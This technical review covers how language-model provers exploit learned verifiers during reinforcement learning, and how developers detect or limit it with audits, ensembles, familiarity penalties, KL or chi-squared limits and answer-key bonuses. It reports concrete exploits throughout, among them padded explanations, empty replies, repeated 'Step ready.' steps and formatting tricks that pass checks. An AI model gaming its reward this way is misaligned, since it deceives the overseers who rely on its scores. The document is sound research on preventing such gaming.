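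The same tests on existing tools show why a low false acceptance rate can mislead. The open-source tool jsonschema accepted none of 80 faulty commands, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A verifier that rejects everything would also pass, so the test needs to include correct answers as well.

The checkers in these experiments were rule-based programs, and a programmer can repair a faulty rule. Researchers can run the same test on a learned verifier, but a failure doesn't identify a line of code to fix. The tests also cover only the kinds of wrong answers their designers included.

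Wan and colleagues explain why a verifier must meet a higher standard as a training reward than in most other uses. When a verifier filters a fixed collection of examples, its errors average out. Training against a verifier searches for its errors, so one rare region of wrong scores can be enough to make it unusable as a reward. Even a test on several thousand random answers can easily miss such a region.

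### Seven faulty verifiers and an exact one

Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether an audit of the verifier can predict how training will go. They used the task of explaining access decisions because a program, the exact verifier, can score the cited reasons exactly. They degraded this verifier in seven ways and trained the same 4-billion-parameter prover in 15 runs of 150 steps, two of them with the exact reward. The exact verifier scored every answer, whichever verifier supplied the reward.

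Before training, explanations of known quality were written for 60 cases. Some cited the right reasons, while others cited only half of them, all possible features, or only irrelevant features. The selection error is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. If the average gap between the verifier's score and the exact score is positive, the verifier scores explanations too highly on average. The table gives the selection error and the average gap, both measured on cases like those used in training, along with the gold reward lost relative to training with the exact verifier. Where two runs used the same verifier, the table lists both runs.

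| What the verifier did | Selection error | Average gap | Gold reward lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.20, 0.23 | Exploited by padding |
| Ignored irrelevant features | 0.19 | +0.05 | 0.18 | Exploited by padding |
| Judged only the decision | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.16 | Reward reached its maximum at once |
| Misread each feature's status 15% of the time | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.19, 0.22 | Learning impaired |
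| Used rules with one missing | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.00, 0.03 | Little or no harm |
| Treated some similar features as one | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.03, 0.07 | Little harm |
| Had a language model pick out the cited features | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.01 | No clear harm |

Two further runs with misreading rates of 5% and 30% lost 0.05 and 0.23.

Only three of the 15 runs, those in the first two rows, ended in exploitation. Selection error alone does not identify them, because the verifier that misread features 15% of the time had nearly the same error as the one that ignored irrelevant features. The sign of the gap separates these two verifiers. The verifier that judged only the decision also had a positive gap, but it gave nearly all answers the same reward. To detect this, the team proposes a short pilot run that counts how often the answers in a group receive different rewards.

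The researchers expected exploitation because, at the start of training, the verifier with a language model gave an average of 0.88 where the exact score was 0.73. However, the audit had found only a small selection error and a negative gap, and the run finished level with the exact-reward runs.

They also fitted a formula:

gold reward lost ≈ β · (selection error) · (share of steps with differing rewards)

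Here β was 1.81 for verifiers with a positive gap and 0.77 for the others. When the researchers repeated the experiments with different software, the formula predicted losses of 0.31 for the verifier in the first row and 0.39 for the verifier that judged only the decision, but the measured losses were 0.08 and 0.03. Verifiers with a positive gap again did more damage per unit of selection error, so the researchers claim the direction of the effect but not its size.

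The claim that an audit and a pilot predict the kind of outcome has better support, but the evidence comes from one recent preprint on one narrow kind of task. The audit behind the formula took place after the first 15 runs, so only the repetitions tested the formula on new results. The formula also used the share of informative steps over each whole run, and the study doesn't show how short a pilot could be. Most importantly, the test explanations included padded ones, and padding was the exploit that RL found. A developer who hadn't thought of padding might have found a much smaller selection error. The audit also needs gold scores, though only for a few hundred texts whose quality the developer controls.

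### Warning signs during training

Signs that developers can track during training are cheaper, but each of them can miss exploitation or appear without it.

| Sign | Exploitation it can miss | Harmless causes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising KL divergence | A trick that spreads without changing most of the answer | Changes in wording or style |
| Changing length or repetition | Wrong answers of ordinary length and form | Problems that need longer solutions |
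| Rejection by verifiers outside training | A blind spot that all the verifiers share | Correct answers in an unfamiliar form |
| Failures in tests before training | Wrong answers of a kind not in the tests | A weakness that the prover never finds |
| Wrong answers in an audited sample | Rare exploits, and errors the auditor also overlooks | Mistakes by the auditor |

KL divergence is more useful for comparing checkpoints of one run than as a fixed threshold. A sudden jump between checkpoints shows which answers to read, but no single threshold would suit the experiments described earlier, in which provers exploited their verifiers at divergences from about 1.4 nats to more than 14.

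Monitoring output length would have exposed the opening braces and the one-sentence solutions, but it failed in Arunkumar's experiments. Explanations shrank from 65 to 57 words on average in one of the runs with padding, and from 65 to 54 in one run with the exact reward. The number of cited features did distinguish the runs, rising from 6.0 to 7.5 with padding and falling from 5.3 to 3.9 with the exact reward. This difference was visible within the first third of training, but noticing it required thinking to count features.

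An average score can hide padding even when the score is exact. Arunkumar's team tested the padding-trained prover on access decisions from five real policies it had not seen in training. Its explanations cited nearly every feature and earned the highest combined score of six versions of the model, 0.779, compared with 0.728 for the untrained version. The lead was within the noise, but a developer looking only at the combined score would have had no reason to suspect the prover. The prover's precision, the share of cited features that mattered, was 0.702, practically the lowest of the six.

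### When several verifiers share a blind spot

A verifier that isn't used in training can provide evidence of exploitation that the training record lacks. If the training verifier's score rises and the outside verifier's score doesn't, the prover may well have found an error that only the training verifier makes. Mahmoud's team used its panel of three stronger models this way. The method depends on the verifiers making different mistakes.

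Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far this holds for language models used as judges. Among ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For these judges it gives about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies, so buying the best judges from several suppliers doesn't solve the problem.

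A modest correlation between the errors of the training verifier and an outside verifier matters more once a prover has found the training verifier's errors. Suppose each verifier misjudges 10% of answers and their errors have a correlation of 0.21. Both are then wrong on about 2.9% of answers, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The outside verifier is therefore wrong on 29% of the answers that the training verifier misjudges. It would still judge most of them correctly, so exploitation spread over many different errors would remain visible.

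RL often settles on one trick, however, so the outside verifiers score nearly the same answer thousands of times. If that trick lies in a shared blind spot, they all accept it every time. Suppose that a fifth of the exploits a prover might find fool every available verifier, and that each outside verifier independently misses 30% of the others. One outside verifier would then miss 44% of exploits and three would miss 22%, but adding more could never bring the miss rate below 20%. Choudhury's several verifiers, for instance, all missed the household-task agent's exploitation.

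Majority voting doesn't remove shared errors either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than the panel because the weaker judges made the same mistakes and outvoted it. Established ways of combining the votes didn't close the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share. To detect exploitation, developers would have to draw those examples from the current prover's accepted answers. A trick the prover has only just begun to use would hardly appear in the original prover's answers, so the judges could seem much more independent on those answers than they are on the current prover's accepted ones.

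## What else postpones or limits exploitation?

Several verifiers can help developers notice exploitation if the verifiers make different mistakes. They can also supply the reward together, so that a prover has to fool all of them at once. Developers can penalize unfamiliar answers, keep the prover close to its original distribution, stop training early, or add a reward that a program can check, none of which requires a larger or retrained verifier.

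### Scoring by the most doubtful verifier

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same job, whose scores a developer combines into one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five preference reward models in a set-up modelled on Gao's. The five members learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The team compared these rules for combining the scores r₁ to r_k:

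mean = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k

worst case = min(r₁, …, r_k)

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ · variance

In an invented example, four verifiers score answer A at 0.9 and the fifth scores it at 0.1, while all five score answer B at 0.7. A has the higher mean, 0.74 to 0.70, but the worst-case rule favours B, 0.7 to 0.1. Subtracting λ times the variance, with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste's team, lowers A's score to 0.69, so B wins narrowly.

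The prover in the main experiments had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies 44 million and the gold model 7 billion. In some runs the team flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. In best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500 (8.4 nats), neither the worst-case nor the uncertainty-weighted rule led to overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles ended with a higher gold reward than single proxies, by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy.

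Overoptimization was harder to control in RL. Over 3,000 steps of PPO, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without a notable loss of gold reward. With a single proxy, the weight had to be 0.2, which reduced the gain significantly.

Ensemble members that share their pretraining also share many mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

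The team then used the 3-billion-parameter models to build ensembles of five for best-of-n selection on a summarization task. A larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the original prover's 90% of the time when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when a single model was used.

Even the more diverse ensembles failed when every member overrated the same feature. After RL on a chat-assistant task, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. The members all rewarded these changes, so the problem showed up in neither the lowest score nor the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but far from the training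 data the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

One of their tasks resembles verification, because the reward model judged whether a summary was consistent with its source document. Ensembles helped little there, and diverse pretraining made hardly any difference. All the ensemble members rewarded short summaries with few numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims contains few errors. Process verifiers that gave a full score to one safe sentence had much the same weakness.

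Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a smaller design, one 1.3-billion-parameter model with three scoring heads, which reached about the same gold reward as three separate models. Because the heads share all their other weights, they probably make many of the same mistakes.

### Combining verdicts on correctness

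The rules that Coste's team compared are special cases of one formula, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*:

cautious reward = −β · log( average of e^(−r/β) )

When β is very large, the result is close to the mean, and as β nears zero it approaches the lowest score. Expanding the formula to second order gives the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). For answer A above, the full formula gives 0.68 at β = 1 and 0.26 at β = 0.1.

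The choice among these rules matters less for verifiers that only accept or reject. If a share m of the verifiers accepts an answer, the mean is m and the variance is m(1 − m). The uncertainty-weighted score m − λm(1 − m) rises with m for any λ up to 1, so under best-of-n selection it ranks answers in the same order as the mean. The worst-case rule differs because it requires every verifier to accept, which can exclude many correct answers. Five independent verifiers that each accept 90% of correct answers would unanimously accept only 59% of them.

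The evidence on ensembles of correctness verifiers is limited, and the gains are small. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that with eight sampled solutions per problem, ensembles of related verifiers were 1.2 to 2.6 points more accurate than their average member. With sixteen, the best simple ensemble beat the best single verifier by 1.2 points. A model trained to combine nine verifiers' outputs reached 52.3%, compared with 59.3% for the best single verifier, because the weak verifiers diluted the strong one's signal and there was little data to learn how to weight them.

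Voting among several models helps less when they make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that its nine judges carried as much information as 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Several fine-tuned copies of one good model are the easiest ensemble to build, but they are therefore probably among the least diverse.

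RL adds a further complication because GRPO compares answers to the same problem with each other. According to *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a single verifier's errors within such a group are correlated, possibly because it misjudges whole groups at once. The paper concludes that adding verifiers to a majority vote does not address this. That conclusion seems too strong, because a verifier that fails on different problems could still help. The data also don't separate correlated errors from differences in problem difficulty.

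### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty with one small extra network. It learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer, and it trains only on answers that the prover normally writes. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so the selection score subtracts the prediction error:

score = r − λ · ‖predicted representation − actual representation‖²

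The test used a 3-billion-parameter prover and up to n = 512 samples per problem. The gold reward was a correct final answer, but the scorer was a general reward model that had not been trained specifically to verify answers. The extra network was trained only on GSM8K training problems. Each cell of the table gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
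|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty reduced the drop after the peak from 7.7 points to 1.5. On the other two benchmarks, the best rule was to pick the most familiar answer without using the reward model. The reward model was evidently misleading on those problems, and a penalty could only partly compensate. Raising the weight on familiarity from a fifth to four fifths increased accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 from 72.5% to 81.0%.

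*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a related penalty for RL. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features h, with estimated weights θ, and the true weights differ from θ by some Δ with ΔᵀΣΔ ≤ B. Here Σ describes how the features vary among the original prover's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest reward consistent with this is

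θᵀh − √B · √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

The penalty grows fastest in directions where the original answers hardly varied. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) instead uses one reward model that outputs a mean and a spread for each answer, then subtracts an uncertainty estimate computed from them from the reward.

A familiarity penalty can't catch an exploit that the original prover already writes often, and it penalizes correct answers written in an unusual form. It would probably have missed the drop in image quality in Chen and Pan's experiment, because the images stayed within the original generator's normal range.

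### Staying close to the original prover

A KL penalty directly limits how far the policy drifts from its starting point, but in the RL runs of Gao and colleagues it did not measurably increase gold reward at a given KL divergence. A penalized run settled earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping.

Even without the penalty, PPO limits how far each update moves the prover from its recent version. This limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the team doesn't know why.

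How well early stopping works depends on when the run stops. Under Gao's RL law, a run that ends at x times the onset distance keeps a fraction x(1 − ln x) of the peak gold reward, whatever the values of α and β. Ending at half the onset distance keeps 85%, while ending at twice the distance keeps 61%. For best-of-n selection the fraction is x(2 − x), so ending at half the distance keeps 75% and ending at twice the distance keeps none. Stopping too early therefore loses less gold reward than stopping too late by the same factor.

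Finding the right point requires outside information. HedgeTune uses a sample of answers with gold scores, and Aouad and colleagues would set the KL limit from the amount of training data. Cheng and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, which they could identify only because their benchmarks had answer keys. Some runs against verifiers collapsed within a few updates, so a developer who checks rarely may miss the peak.

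KL limits are also weak against rare exploits. In the earlier example, an exploit that grows from one in a million answers to 1% adds only 0.08 nats. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ² = average over y from π of ( π(y)/π₀(y) ) − 1

That exploit and best-of-200 selection both have a χ² of about 100, but best-of-200 has a much higher KL divergence, 4.3 nats. Raising a KL limit therefore allows the exploit long before best-of-200, whereas raising a χ² limit allows both at about the same point.

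The argument rests on a theorem. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the original prover's average, and let r be their correlation on its answers. The proxy is then r times the gold reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the gold reward. Optimization can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², so

gold gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

This guarantee holds however the errors depend on the answer, but it is weak. With r = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, it ensures a gain of 0.38 standard deviations for best-of-10. For best-of-100 the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any gain.

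Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the limit to changes in occupancy, meaning how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there, rather than to changes in individual actions. An agent that acts many times can stay close to the original policy in each action and still end up in very different situations. In a simulator for diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes one response, limiting the change in occupancy is the same as limiting the change in its answers.

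The table shows the median true reward over five training runs in two of the five environments. Higher is better, and the glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Limit | Chatbot | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL, on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| χ², on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| χ², on occupancy | same as on actions | −47.6 |
| Original policy, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 |

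Limiting occupancy clearly helped in the glucose task. For the chatbot, χ² beat KL by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Each entry also uses the best of several penalty weights, chosen by the true reward, which a developer would not have. The comparison includes no unpenalized run stopped at its peak, so it doesn't contradict Gao's finding that a KL penalty amounts to early stopping. Limiting occupancy is also harder, because the team had to train another network to estimate the divergence.

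### Adding a reward that a program can check

An empty reply may score well with a process verifier, but it can't match an answer key. The key doesn't have to cover every problem. Cheng's team had answers for about 800 of its 8,000 training problems, chosen at random, and added 1 to the reward for a correct final answer on those. These problems weren't marked, so the prover couldn't learn to give empty replies only on the others. With process rewards in minimum form, the run stayed about as stable as one that used only answer keys, while the run without any keys failed at step 270.

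The bonus has to outweigh the reward gained from the exploit. Suppose the process verifier scores an empty reply g higher than a real attempt, a share f of problems has an answer key, and real attempts succeed with probability s. The empty reply gets a lower average reward only if f·s > g. With f = 0.1 and s = 0.6, this condition fails once g reaches 0.06.

If the developer adds up positive step scores, the excess reward has no upper limit, as the prover that repeated "Step ready." showed. Cheng's run with summed scores collapsed just as early with the answer check as without it. The minimum rule bounds the process reward, so a fixed bonus may outweigh it.

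The mixed reward also gave the best accuracy with all three provers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% when answer keys were used on every problem. The five listed scores for the process verifier alone also average 48.3%, though the paper reports 49.3%. Most of the five-point gain came from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The reported AMC23 scores are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 problems and nine more correct answers. With the mixed reward, the other two provers gained 2 and 3 points over the process verifier alone.

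In the run with doubled process rewards, which collapsed at step 365, wrong answers had been longer and more repetitive than right ones for some time. This did no harm until the answer check began to accept such answers, after which neither reward caught these errors. It is unclear how much the doubled weight contributed to the collapse.

The order of the two judges also matters. Huang's learned verifier came second and could only add acceptances, so the opening braces got through. If both judges must accept, the program blocks such answers, but the prover also gets no reward for correct answers in formats the program can't read.

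### Where no program can check the answer

For many tasks, a program can check only part of what matters. In the access-decision task of Arunkumar and colleagues, checking the decision would not have stopped the padding exploit, because the padded explanations also gave the right decision.

A check can also be out of date. When the team removed one rule from an access policy, the program's decisions changed on 10.1% of all possible requests. Removing another rule changed decisions on 2.3%. A developer without the true policy could not have noticed either error.

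Developers could also train a prover on tasks that have an exact check and then use it on tasks that don't. Arunkumar's tests on real policies came close to this. Training with the exact reward had clearly helped on artificial policies, but it brought no significant gain on the real ones and no loss, whereas the padding habit did carry over. These results come from one small model on one kind of task.

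When no check is available, developers have to rely on ensembles, uncertainty penalties and distance limits, or pay people to check a sample, as in audit-based correction. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* interprets recent efforts to harden and combine verifiers as an admission that any single learned check is open to attack.

### Moving the onset or stopping before it

Plotting gold reward against KL divergence, with and without a given measure, shows whether the measure delays exploitation or only stops the run earlier. If it delays exploitation, gold reward peaks at a higher KL divergence, whereas if it only stops the run, the two curves coincide until one ends.

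Cautious ensembles delayed the onset of exploitation in Coste's best-of-n experiments, where no peak appeared within 8.4 nats. Yu's familiarity penalty reduced the decline and raised the peak on GSM8K. With answer checks on a tenth of the problems, Cheng's prover got past the point where it had failed without checks. These measures change which answers earn reward, so they can postpone exploitation until the prover finds a wrong answer that still earns a high combined reward.

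Early stopping doesn't change the reward, and neither did the KL penalty in Gao's experiments. Both can preserve a gain the prover has already made, but they can't increase the maximum gain. A χ² limit could in principle do more, because it strongly restricts rare exploits while still allowing ordinary improvement. Laidlaw's chatbot results are too close to show whether it does so for language models.
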